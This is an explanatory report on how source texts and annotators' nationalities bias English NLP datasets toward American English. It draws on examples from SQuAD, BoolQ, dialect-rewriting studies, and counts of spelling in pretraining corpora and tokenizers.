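# How annotators' origins and source texts bias English language datasets

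## How an English dataset comes to favour one community

A language dataset is a collection of text, usually with human judgements attached, used to build or test computer systems. Search engines, spam filters, translation programs and chatbots depend on these datasets. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds them, have often treated English as one language with one set of speakers. But each English dataset comes from particular texts, such as Wikipedia articles or newspaper reports, and carries the judgements of particular people, often residents of one or two countries. A system that learns from it may work less well for people who spell, abbreviate or phrase things differently, or may treat their English as a mistake. This can happen without anyone intending it, mostly because researchers make ordinary, convenient choices.

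### Varieties of English

A variety of English is a recognisable form of the language tied to a country, region or community. NLP researchers mostly call this a "dialect". Varieties differ in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "I might could help you with that", from the southern United States, Australia and New Zealand, and "Inside tent can not see leh!", from Singapore. New forms arise as speakers adapt the language to local needs. Purdue OWL's *World Englishes* explains that the British say "off-licence" where Americans say "liquor store" because British law separates shops that sell alcohol to take away from pubs that serve it.

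Many papers sort varieties of English using a model by the linguist Braj Kachru. The inner circle contains countries where English is the primary language, such as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The outer circle contains countries where English has a colonial history, including India, Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan, Singapore and the Philippines. The expanding circle contains countries like China and Japan, where people use English without that history. Kachru argued against ranking the circles, although the layout suggests a ranking. In his 1996 conference paper *Norms, Models, and Identities*, he counted Singapore, Nigeria, Kenya and India among the countries that provide their own norms, alongside the United States and Britain. On that view, a Nigerian usage that differs from the American one is Nigerian English rather than an error.

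Dictionaries record few words from some national varieties of English. Wong (2026), in *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects*, counted entries by national variety in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found 16,191 for British English, 15,923 for American, 721 for Indian, 19 for Malaysian and none for Kenyan or Pakistani. The volunteer-written Wiktionary had 65 Kenyan and 132 Pakistani entries. A dataset builder therefore has few references for checking whether an unfamiliar word is a misspelling or valid Kenyan English.

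The circles group countries, so they miss varieties within a country, such as African American English. They also hide how widely British conventions have spread. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* that colonial rule established British usage in the schools, courts and newspapers of India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand. An American dataset can therefore be a poor fit for readers in Lagos or Mumbai even when no local vocabulary is involved.

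### From source text to finished labels

Suppose a team wants a dataset of online comments, each marked polite or rude. It first needs a source corpus, the existing text from which it will take its examples. Teams often choose whatever is convenient, such as a newspaper archive, Wikipedia or text that a crawler has copied from the web. For years researchers trained grammar-analysis programs on Wall Street Journal articles, and *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that such programs work best on the language of middle-aged white men. This bias is nicknamed the "Wall Street Journal effect". Web text is uneven too. C4, a widely used crawl, consists mainly of pages from .com and .org addresses, with much smaller shares from national domains such as .co.uk. Nayeem and Rafiei also found that American forms were more common than British ones in all six of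 the pretraining corpora (the text collections from which language models first learn) that they checked.

The team then selects passages, perhaps by searching for keywords, taking posts from one country, or keeping only what a program recognises as English. Joshi and colleagues note that tweets from a single country will mostly be in that country's dialects, and that such datasets are hard to identify afterwards unless their creators mention the restriction. They also cite a study in which language-detection software did worse on African American English. A team that filters with such software loses some of this writing before anyone reads it.

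Guidelines then tell annotators, the people who label the examples, how to decide. A rule such as "mark comments that sound unnatural" is incomplete until someone decides whose sense of natural English to use. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) identifies the set of permitted labels, the wording of the instructions and the choice of annotators as separate sources of bias. Readers often cannot check the wording. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, and found that guidelines had been released for 34.1% of the tasks.

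Geography enters a dataset most openly through recruitment. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand emotion, accepted only annotators living in Britain or the United States, so that their English would be comparable. That aim is reasonable, but the rule uses residence as a stand-in for skill and excludes fluent speakers who live elsewhere, such as in Nairobi. A pool can lean the same way without so strict a rule. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), an English dataset about warmth and competence, 47.2% of annotators were born in the United States, 38.9% in Britain and 8.8% in Canada. All other countries, including Nigeria, Ghana, Singapore and Australia, together accounted for 5.1%.

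Not all annotators are American or British. Of the annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), 56% came from India and 24% from Nigeria, though their work concerned operating computers rather than English prose.

Several annotators usually label each example, and they disagree. Haber and colleagues, quoted by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, describe a dataset in which three annotators checked each of 15,000 comments for online attacks. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments and two out of three agreed on the rest, so a majority vote would overrule one annotator on about half the comments.

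Such votes shrink minorities, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Take an invented phrase that is friendly in Nigerian English and rude in American English. Let a share *p* of a large annotator pool be Nigerian and the rest American, and let three people drawn at random label each example. The friendly reading wins only if at least two of the three are Nigerian, which happens with probability

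3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The friendly reading wins 10.4% of the time if a fifth of the pool is Nigerian, and 0.7% of the time if a twentieth is. Any group below half of the pool gets less than its share of the final labels. Dataset authors could instead keep every judgement as a distribution (one "rude", two "polite"), but they rarely do. Among the audit's 2022–2025 tasks, papers described majority voting for 12.0%, distributions for 0.6%, and no method of settling disagreements for about three quarters.

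### Whose text, and who judges it

Bias enters at these steps mainly through whose text the dataset contains and who judges that text. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) calls the first selection bias, where the examples do not represent the people the system is for, and the second label bias, where the recorded labels differ from the ideal ones. The paper also describes bias that comes from how a system turns words into numbers and from fitting the model, which can exaggerate a small imbalance in the data.

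The two routes are worth separating because fixing one leaves the other in place. If the team adds Nigerian comments but keeps its American annotators, the friendly phrase enters the dataset with the label "rude". If it hires Nigerian annotators but keeps the American comments, the phrase never comes up. The routes merge in some datasets, where annotators write the examples themselves and their own English becomes the text.

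*GENDIS* (2026) addresses bias from both source texts and annotators' origins in a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, where three nationals of each country labelled that country's comments. *GENDIS* warns that panels this small cannot tie a disagreement to any particular trait of the annotators. Matching annotators to comments by nationality also relies on a guess that nationality is the trait that matters. *Predictive Biases* observes that researchers cannot know in advance which attribute of speakers to control for. Class, age or religion might divide a comment's readers more than nationality does.

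### Three kinds of mismatch

When the text in a dataset and a user's text come from different varieties of English, they usually differ in spelling, abbreviations or vocabulary, including words that both varieties have but use differently. The spelling and vocabulary examples below, and the date formats, come from the lists and parallel passages that Nayeem and Rafiei compiled. The two abbreviations are everyday usage in India and Britain. The last column describes what a system trained only on American text would probably do, based on reasoning rather than measurement.

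| Kind | Example | What the system would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | British "colour", American "color" | A search for one spelling misses pages with the other |
| Abbreviation | "PIN": in India also a postal code (Postal Index Number), elsewhere usually a bank code | A privacy filter deletes part of an Indian address as if it were a secret |
| Abbreviation | "GP": in Britain a family doctor | A health service's search page finds nothing about doctors |
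| Vocabulary | British "lorry", American "truck" | A traffic monitor overlooks reports of lorry accidents |
| Same word, two meanings | "Chips": American crisps, British French fries | An ordering program sends the wrong food |
| Same word, two meanings | "First floor": street level in America, one storey up in Britain | A delivery goes to the wrong floor |

Some evidence supports the spelling row. Nayeem and Rafiei cite Chari and colleagues, who found that search systems retrieve worse results when query and documents follow different spelling conventions.

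Words that British and American English share but use differently are probably the worse problem. A program can flag "lorry" if the word is missing from its vocabulary, but it will apply whatever meaning it has for "chips" without flagging anything. Numeric dates cause the same problem because 03/04/2024 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States, and both are valid dates.

### Why a test from the same source hides the error

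The last steps are training and testing. A team normally splits its examples at random, trains the system on the larger part and keeps the rest as a test set. This guards against a system that has only memorised its training examples, but not against a gap in the source.

Suppose a furniture shop collects 1,000 messages from American customers and has each one labelled "delivery vehicle", "paint" or "other". It uses 800 of them to train a simple classifier, a program that assigns messages to categories. The classifier learns to label messages containing "truck" as "delivery vehicle", those containing "color" as "paint", and the rest as "other". It correctly labels 196 of the 200 messages held back for testing, or 98%.

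The shop then opens a branch in Leeds. "Your lorry blocked my drive" goes to "other", and so does "The colour is wrong". The classifier fails on every such message, and the score of 98% gave no hint of it, because the 200 test messages came from the same American customers as the other 800. The general reason is that overall accuracy is a weighted average,

*A* = (1 − *s*)·*a*₁ + *s*·*a*₂,

where *a*₁ is accuracy on the first variety, *a*₂ accuracy on the second, and *s* the second variety's share of the test set. When *s* is zero, *a*₂ drops out, and it could be anything from perfect to hopeless without changing the score.

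A test set with only a few British messages can still hide a classifier's failure on them. Suppose ten of the 200 messages are replaced with British ones about lorries and colours, and the classifier gets 186 of the 190 American messages right but none of the British ones. Its overall score is still 93%, which most people would accept. The failure shows only when the two groups are scored separately, at 98% and 0%.

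*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) uses the term evaluation bias for cases where the test data do not represent the population the system will serve. This bias affects both public and private benchmarks, the fixed test sets that researchers use to compare systems. According to Joshi and colleagues, the standard English benchmarks contain mainly Standard American English. One of these is MMLU, a set of exam-style questions that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-4. They point out that countries such as India have more English speakers than the United States, Australia and England.

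The toy classifier is an exaggerated example. A large language model's pretraining text contains "lorry" many times, so the model will rarely fail outright on the word. Its weaknesses are more likely to be matters of degree, which makes them even harder to find with a single overall score.

### Separate harms

Lower accuracy is the easiest harm for researchers to measure. Joshi and colleagues list examples across several tasks, including popular models that score worse on standard language-understanding tests when the text is in African American English.

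Misrepresentation is a separate problem, because a system can interpret someone's words correctly and still portray them badly. The same survey cites research in which ChatGPT's replies to non-standard varieties of English were prone to stereotyping, and other research in which a person's dialect altered language models' judgements about employability and criminality. In a milder form of misrepresentation, a system replaces one community's standard with another's. An editorial in the South African newspaper The Citizen, *SA spelling goes from bad to wors thanks to AI* (2026), complains about devices that change "aluminium" to "aluminum". It offers no measurements, but the devices it describes recognise the word correctly and change only its spelling.

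Missing documentation harms people less directly, by making the other two problems hard to trace. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that for tasks from 2022 to 2025, papers gave the annotators' country of residence in 14.7% of cases and their country of origin in 2.9%. The first figure is generous because it counts even phrases like "English-speaking country". Both are approximate because a language model extracted the details, and it matched the team's human-checked answers 79.9% of the time. A dataset's annotators may also have been carefully chosen even if its paper doesn't describe them. But without that description, a user in Nairobi who gets poor results from a system can't tell whether the source text, the annotators or something else is responsible. Data statements, which are written records of whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it, are meant to provide this information.

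## Question-answering benchmarks written from Wikipedia articles

A question-answering benchmark tests whether a program can answer questions, usually after reading a passage. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, the passages come from Wikipedia, and paid workers in the United States and Canada wrote the questions. Either the source text or the annotators could have biased the dataset towards North American English, and researchers have found it hard to separate the two effects.

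### How Stanford researchers built SQuAD

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar et al., 2016) used 536 articles picked at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked pages link to an article. It took 23,215 paragraphs from them, leaving out any shorter than 500 characters. An article that few others link to, perhaps one on a small Kenyan town, would probably not have made the top 10,000.

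They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker had to be located in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and have a 97% acceptance rate. Workers could have grown up elsewhere, so a Nigerian living in Toronto could qualify.

Workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting each answer. They were told to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying from the paragraph. This made it harder for a program to find the answer by matching words, but it also put the workers' vocabulary into the dataset. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that a third used synonyms for words in the answer sentence, such as "called" for "referred to". A worker avoiding the word "lorry" would probably have written "truck", though the researchers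 did not count swaps of that kind. The answers kept the article's wording and spelling, which may be American or British.

SQuAD had 107,785 questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues split the articles at random, with 80% for training and the rest for development and testing. Because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test questions, a model could score well on the test set but do worse on questions written by other people.

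### BoolQ and its search users

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the 16,000 yes/no questions in BoolQ from anonymised Google queries, such as "Is there a seat belt law in New Hampshire?", rather than having annotators write them. Annotators first decided whether a question was comprehensible, unambiguous and factual. They then looked for a passage in a Wikipedia article that answered it, and marked the answer "yes" or "no".

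Paid workers' phrasing therefore stayed out of the questions, but Clark and colleagues still filtered the queries. They kept a query only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the first five search results, so Wikipedia still limited the topics. To find yes/no questions, they selected queries that began with one of 13 words, such as "is", "did" or "can". According to the linguistic database used in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a yes/no question in Indian or Singaporean English need not begin with such a verb. The filter would have removed a query like "you can drive with a beer in Texas". Nobody knows how many such queries it removed, because Clark and colleagues did not report where the searchers lived.

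SQuAD and BoolQ are now mainly of historical interest as tests of the strongest models. The best program in the original SQuAD paper scored 51.0% on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, while people scored 86.8%. On BoolQ, the best early model reached 80.4% accuracy. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached 87.7% on the BoolQ questions that Pan and colleagues used. BoolQ's annotators agreed with a careful check by three of its authors only 90% of the time, which leaves little room for meaningful improvement.

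Researchers still use these benchmarks. In September 2024, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler selected 30 popular benchmarks for *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025), using citation counts, active leaderboards and the reports published with 40 leading or well-liked models. Their selection included SQuAD and BoolQ.

### Which countries the questions mention

Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, devised a way to compare a dataset's content with the places where its language's speakers live. For question-answering datasets they looked at the questions and ignored the passages. The method has three steps:

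1. Find the named entities in each question, meaning the people, places and organisations.
2. Match each entity to its entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.
3. Use the entry to assign countries. A person counts towards the countries of birth, death and citizenship, a place towards the country that contains it, and an organisation towards its location or headquarters.

One entity can count for several countries. Albert Einstein, for example, counts for both Germany and the United States because he was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. Faisal and colleagues then calculated the share of entities that belonged to countries where many people speak the dataset's language. For English, they also compared Natural Questions, a larger Google dataset whose collection method BoolQ reused, with the multilingual datasets TyDi-QA and MLQA.

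| English questions from | Entities from English-speaking countries | Countries with no entities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | 53% | 80 |

India ranked third among English-speaking countries in Natural Questions and seventh in SQuAD. Faisal and colleagues call Natural Questions a good example of a representative dataset, which they attribute to people all over the world using Google. Its size also helps, because it had more than twice as many questions as SQuAD and so more chances to mention a small country.

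The 80% figure offers little reassurance, because a dataset entirely about the United States would score 100%. Kraft and colleagues found that 56% of the locations associated with entities in BoolQ were the United States, 9% the United Kingdom and 2% Canada, so real search queries may be broader than workers' questions and still be mostly about America.

Faisal and colleagues also found that a country's gross domestic product was the best single predictor of how often a dataset mentions it. In SQuAD, gross domestic product explained 52% of the variation between countries and population explained 28%. In Natural Questions, they explained 54% and 40%. These correlations have several possible explanations, including Wikipedia's preference for Western subjects. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata probably shares that preference, so measurements that rely on Wikidata may miss entities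 from poorer countries.

The bigger limitation for this report is that the method maps topics, which are a poor guide to varieties of English. For example, it would count a question about Texas as American even if someone in Mumbai wrote it in Indian English.

It is also unclear how much the choice of topics hurts accuracy in English. Faisal and colleagues broke down results by region for a model trained on SQuAD and machine translations of it. In Telugu, an Indian language, the model scored almost 20 points lower on questions about Asia than on questions about Europe. In English, it scored higher on questions about Asia, with an F1 of 84.0 compared with 74.7 for Europe. The test sets were small, so the English result may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that SQuAD's Western topics made models worse at English questions about Asia.

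### What the papers disclose about annotators

Researchers can't tell whether North American annotators cause North American content without knowing who the annotators were. Kraft and colleagues tried to find out by reading the papers behind their 30 benchmarks, with a second reader checking each one. They also analysed the contents of 20 of the datasets.

Human annotators worked on 29 of the 30 benchmarks, but the papers for 17 of those 29 gave no demographic information about them. Only four papers, those for SQuAD, DROP, OpenBookQA and MATH, mentioned where annotators were recruited or came from, and all four referred to the United States, Canada or North America. BoolQ's paper gave neither recruitment criteria nor demographics, so readers can't tell who judged which questions were "comprehensible" enough to keep.

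Kraft and colleagues found that most locations in the datasets were in North America and Western Europe, which matched the benchmark authors' mainly Western institutions. They could not test whether the creators' identity caused this, because too few papers described the annotators. The four that named a location would have allowed little comparison, since their annotators all came from the same region. Several of the benchmarks also relied on Wikipedia, which could produce the same pattern regardless of who wrote the questions.

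SQuAD does fairly well in this audit because it discloses that its workers were restricted to two countries. A benchmark that states no such rule might have had an equally narrow pool without readers knowing.

The gap extends beyond question answering. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details of 13,462 dataset contributions from papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. For 74.0% they could not establish which country's people or content the dataset represented, even when they accepted indirect evidence. English makes this worse because many countries use it. It appeared in 70.7% of the records without an established country and 49.9% of those with an explicit one. The United States, the United Kingdom and India made up about half of the English records that stated a country. Nwatu and colleagues warn that a low count for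 a country means poor documentation in these papers, and that datasets for it may exist elsewhere.

### Models that recognise individual annotators

There is indirect evidence that the people who write a benchmark leave traces in it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets in which workers wrote full sentences and the creators recorded who wrote what: OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. The study did not include SQuAD.

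A few people wrote most of the examples, especially in the two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model then close to the best available, to predict which of the five most productive workers had written an example, or whether someone else had. For the top workers on CommonsenseQA, it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, the scores stayed below 0.5.

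To test whether recognising a question's writer affects a model's answers, Geva and colleagues trained models on some workers' questions and tested them on other workers' questions, then compared the results with those from an ordinary random split. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by between 12 and 23 points for all five groups of unseen workers. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, with drops in about half the cases.

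Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen workers' questions simply because those questions were harder. They moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific worker's questions into the training data while keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but changed only marginally on MNLI. If the questions were simply harder, a few more examples from the same worker should not have helped so much on the first two datasets.

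Geva and colleagues did not study nationality or dialect. According to the audit, OpenBookQA's workers were North American, so the models were picking up differences between individuals from the same region. A model could probably also learn habits shared by a whole country's annotators, but that is an inference. A random split like SQuAD's would hide either problem, because the same worker can appear in both the training and test data. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the two, which would reveal an individual's habits but miss national ones if all the annotators lived in the same country.

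### Rewriting the questions in other varieties

In October 2025 Pan and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. They rewrote the questions in BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ (a set of science exam questions) with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from different varieties of English. They used African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern US English, and left the answers and supporting passages unchanged. The models Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini then answered the original and rewritten questions.

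Pan and colleagues tested models on BoolQ questions rewritten in Indian English, using for each model only the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. Gemma 2B scored 86.9% and GPT-4o mini 93.6%. Because each model's baseline was therefore 100%, any rewording could only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

They chose questions the model had already answered correctly because a model that can answer in one variety of English but not in another serves some users worse. But this selection also includes lucky guesses. A program that answers yes/no questions by flipping a coin will get about half of them right. If only those questions are reworded and asked again, it will score about 50% on them. Its accuracy will seem to have fallen by 50 points, although the rewording had no effect.

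Pan and colleagues also report accuracy on all the rewritten questions, which accounts for changes in both directions. The table below combines their percentages and counts for BoolQ in Indian English. The two middle rows are approximate because they are calculated from those rounded figures.

| | Gemma 2B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten questions | 9,321 | 9,321 |
| Correct in the original wording | 6,650 | 8,175 |
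| Changed from right to wrong | 870 | 520 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 570 | 310 |
| Accuracy before and after | 71.3%, 68.1% | 87.7%, 85.4% |

The net fall is 3.2 points for Gemma 2B and 2.3 for GPT-4o mini, much less than the 13.1 and 6.4 points in the selected results. Questions that the models got right only after the rewriting offset more than half of the losses.

On MMLU questions rewritten in Singaporean English, Gemma 2B lost 21.6 points in the selected results, the largest fall in the study. But its accuracy over all the rewritten questions was 34.1%, the same as on the originals. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so many of the model's correct answers were probably luck.

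Some of the unselected comparisons also need care. GPT-4o mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, but that figure compares its score on the 6,772 questions the program changed with a baseline covering all 11,672. On those 6,772 questions, its accuracy fell by about one point, from 66.5% in the original wording to 65.4% in the changed wording. The Indian English figures for BoolQ are hardly affected by this problem, because the program changed nearly every question.

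Falls of two or three points remain unexplained. Pan and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too little text in these varieties, but did not test this.

### Whether any rewording would do the same

A model might stumble over Indian English in particular, or it might stumble over any change to a familiar question. To tell these apart, researchers need a paraphrase control, meaning a second rewording of the same questions that stays within standard American English. If *A*ₚ is the accuracy on those paraphrases and *A*ᵥ the accuracy on the versions in another variety, the effect of the variety is

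*A*ₚ − *A*ᵥ.

The score on the original wording cancels out. Pan and colleagues do not describe such a control, so their results cannot show how much of the drop in score comes from the variety of English.

Some of it probably does not. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five ordinary paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including MMLU and SciQ. The scores of the 34 models they tested fell significantly, although the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. They left out BoolQ because it offers only two answers. Familiarity with the original wording could make the problem worse for BoolQ, because Pan and colleagues started from 9,427 of its questions, the same number as in its public training set, which the models may have seen.

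Pan and colleagues found some evidence that particular grammatical forms affect accuracy. Dropping "the" rarely reduced it, but replacing "there" with "it", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it changed. A reader who doesn't use that construction might also take "it" to refer to something else, so the replacement may change the question's clarity as well as its variety of English.

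The test could also understate the harm. Multi-VALUE's rules come from a database of spontaneous speech, and people may write differently from how they speak. Pan and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on text produced by the program.

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing comparison. The researchers reworded questions from MMLU and from BBQ, a test of social bias, in five ways: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, a more formal style, and African American English. Automatic filters checked that each version followed its instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Across nine models, the five rewordings often had uneven effects, which a single drop from the original score would have hidden. The filters were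 imperfect, particularly for the active and passive versions, and the study included neither BoolQ nor Indian English.

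## American and British spelling from training text to chatbot output

Spelling allows a cleaner comparison than reworded questions, because "color" and "colour" mean the same thing and a program can count both in almost any text. Nayeem and Rafiei used pairs like this to compare American and British English in the text language models learn from, the way models split words, the probabilities they assign and the answers they write. American English had an advantage in all four, but it is much less clear how far this affects users.

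### Counting matched pairs

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs by hand from reference works and websites. In 1,538 pairs the spelling differs, as in "center" and "centre". In the other 275 the words differ, as in "elevator" and "lift". For each pair they calculated the American share,

*P* = *f*(American) / (*f*(American) + *f*(British)),

where *f* is the number of times a form appears in a corpus. If "color" appears 750 times and "colour" 250 times, the American share is 750/1,000, or 75%.

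Averaging the American shares of different word pairs can give quite a different result from pooling their counts. Suppose the same corpus contains "elevator" 10 times and "lift" 30 times, an American share of 25%. Averaging this with the first pair's 75% gives 50%. Pooling the counts gives 760 American words out of 1,040, or 73%, because the more common pair counts for more.

The counts also ignore context. British writers use "program" for software and "programme" for television, so a British article about a computer program counts as American. "Lift" causes the opposite error, because it counts as British even when Americans use it as a verb. Pairs like "organize" and "organise" make up about 12% of the list, although some British publishers, notably Oxford University Press, prefer "-ize". Nayeem and Rafiei dropped "mail" and "post" from one dataset, where "post" often meant an online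 post, but how much error remains is unknown.

### A score for whole phrases

Single words miss differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". To capture these, Nayeem and Rafiei built a scoring method called DIALIGN, which works as follows:

1. Take every run of two to five consecutive words in a text.
2. Discard runs that contain the name of a person, place or organisation, and runs made up entirely of very common words such as "of the".
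3. Look up each remaining run in the American and British collections of Google Books, and average its yearly frequency from 1950 to 2022. Discard it if either collection lacks it.
4. Calculate log₂(*f*ₐ/*f*ᵦ), where *f*ₐ is the American frequency and *f*ᵦ the British one. The result is 1 if the run is twice as common in American books, and −3 if it is eight times as common in British books.
5. Multiply the size of that number by |*f*ₐ − *f*ᵦ| / (*f*ₐ + *f*ᵦ), so that runs with similar frequencies count for little. Multiply again by 1.5 if the run contains a word from the list of pairs.
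6. Add up the American and British points separately. The American share of the total is the text's score.

Suppose a text has only two useful runs. "At the weekend" is eight times as common in British books, which gives 3 × 7/9 = 2.33 British points. "The program was" is twice as common in American books, which gives 1 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 American points. The text scores 0.5/2.83, or 18% American, so DIALIGN classifies it as British. (The frequencies are invented.)

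Nayeem and Rafiei tested the method on 750 short passages from HuffPost's US news and 750 from the BBC's coverage of England. It classified 93.18% correctly. Without the two multiplications in step 5, it classified 91.31% correctly, so most of its accuracy comes from the basic frequency comparison.

The labels in this test came from the publisher, and the two publishers cover different subjects. A phrase like "the county council" is probably more common in British books, whoever writes them. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge this difference and argue that removing names and using short runs limits its effect. But short runs can still reveal a topic, so DIALIGN probably partly measures a text's topic.

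### Six pretraining corpora

The table gives the American percentages for the six public corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei checked.

| Corpus | Contents | Spelling | Vocabulary | DIALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 86.81 | 75.00 | 79.90 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77.34 | 68.35 | 74.04 |
| Dolma (sample) | Mixed | 77.30 | 67.77 | 75.13 |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixed | 76.03 | 66.05 | 72.38 |
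| C4 | Web pages | 75.12 | 67.00 | 73.67 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 72.94 | 61.43 | 72.18 |

Wikipedia is the least American of the six corpora, although its phrase score is almost the same as RedPajama's. BookCorpus is the most American. The DIALIGN column uses 10,000 documents from each corpus, but BookCorpus's "documents" average only about 17 tokens, roughly a sentence, so its phrase score is probably the least reliable.

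An earlier count used a different word list and reached a similar result. Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis (2023), in *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models*, counted documents that used only American or only British forms. Of these documents, 70% used American spelling in C4 and 78% did in MS MARCO, a dataset for training and testing search systems. The American majority is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of words in one list.

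OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training text of their main models, so these percentages may not hold for GPT-4o or Claude. Both companies probably use a lot of web text, which makes a similar imbalance likely.

### Wikipedia's rule on national varieties

Wikipedia's Manual of Style recommends using one variety of English consistently within an article and choosing words common to all varieties where possible. If the subject has strong ties to an English-speaking country, editors should use that country's English. Quotations and proper names keep their original spelling. The help page *Help:National varieties of English* lists 17 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Pakistani and Malawian English but not Kenyan.

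In *Choice of national variety in the English-language Wikipedia*, Hiltunen (2014) tested whether articles follow the rule by counting words with distinct British and American spellings in three samples of 1,000 articles. The articles came from an April 2010 copy of Wikipedia, and each was at least 1,000 words long.

| Articles | British spellings | American spellings |
|---|---|---|
| With ties to the United Kingdom | 88% | 12% |
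| With ties to the United States | 6% | 94% |
| Chosen at random | 33% | 67% |

An article about the British army uses the spelling "reorganised", while one about the American army uses "organizing".

The rule may be only part of the explanation. People from Leeds are probably more likely than Texans to edit the article on Leeds, and they would write "colour" even without the rule. Hiltunen thinks both the rule and the editors' backgrounds matter, and attributes the American majority in the random sample to the number of American editors. In a 2011 survey, 20% of Wikipedia's editors lived in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom. But Hiltunen did not check who had written each article, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

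Spelling in Wikipedia depends heavily on the topic. If a team builds a question-answering dataset from articles about American subjects, it will get mostly American spelling, perhaps without noticing. Wikipedia also affects which web pages enter some corpora, because their builders use it as a model of good writing when they filter pages.

### Text used after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train models on instructions, conversations and judgements of which answers are better. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public datasets of this kind, with 11.6 million examples in total, and found 28.9 million uses of words from their list, 76.17% of them American. The American share was a majority in every dataset, ranging from 65.29% in Databricks Dolly to 89.72% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct.

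Spelling in datasets of preference and safety judgements was 80.94% American overall. This figure covers all the text in each dataset, so it doesn't show whether annotators preferred answers with American spelling. Testing that would require comparing the answers they chose with those they rejected. Language models wrote the answers in many of these datasets, so the annotators' own spelling hardly appears in them.

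Text written by models could pass on the imbalance toward American spelling. A language model wrote the instructions in WizardLM, for example. If chatbots use American spelling by default and developers train new models on their output, the new models will see even more of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant, and that dataset is 83.08% American. Nayeem and Rafiei did not test whether model output adds to the imbalance in this way.

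### How tokenizers cut British words

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Most current models use byte-pair encoding to choose the tokens. This method starts with single bytes, which for English are mostly single letters. It then repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, until there are as many tokens as the developers want. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces.

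Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, give the example of "jumper", the British word for a sweater. A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens split it into "j" and "umper", while one with 64,000 kept it whole. A British word that is rare in the tokenizer's training sample needs a larger vocabulary to get its own token.

Nayeem and Rafiei measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, for nine tokenizers. Five of them are shown here.

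| Tokenizer (developer's country) | Spelling: American, British | Vocabulary: American, British |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (United States) | 2.65, 2.77 | 2.21, 2.57 |
| StableLM 2 (United Kingdom) | 2.73, 2.86 | 2.27, 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 2.71, 2.80 | 2.37, 2.67 |
| Falcon3 (United Arab Emirates) | 2.44, 2.56 | 2.03, 2.41 |
| Velvet (Italy) | 2.90, 2.88 | 2.40, 2.72 |

British spellings needed about 4.5% more tokens than American ones in GPT-4o, and British vocabulary about 16% more. Velvet was the only one of the nine to use fewer tokens for British spellings, and the difference was small and not statistically significant.

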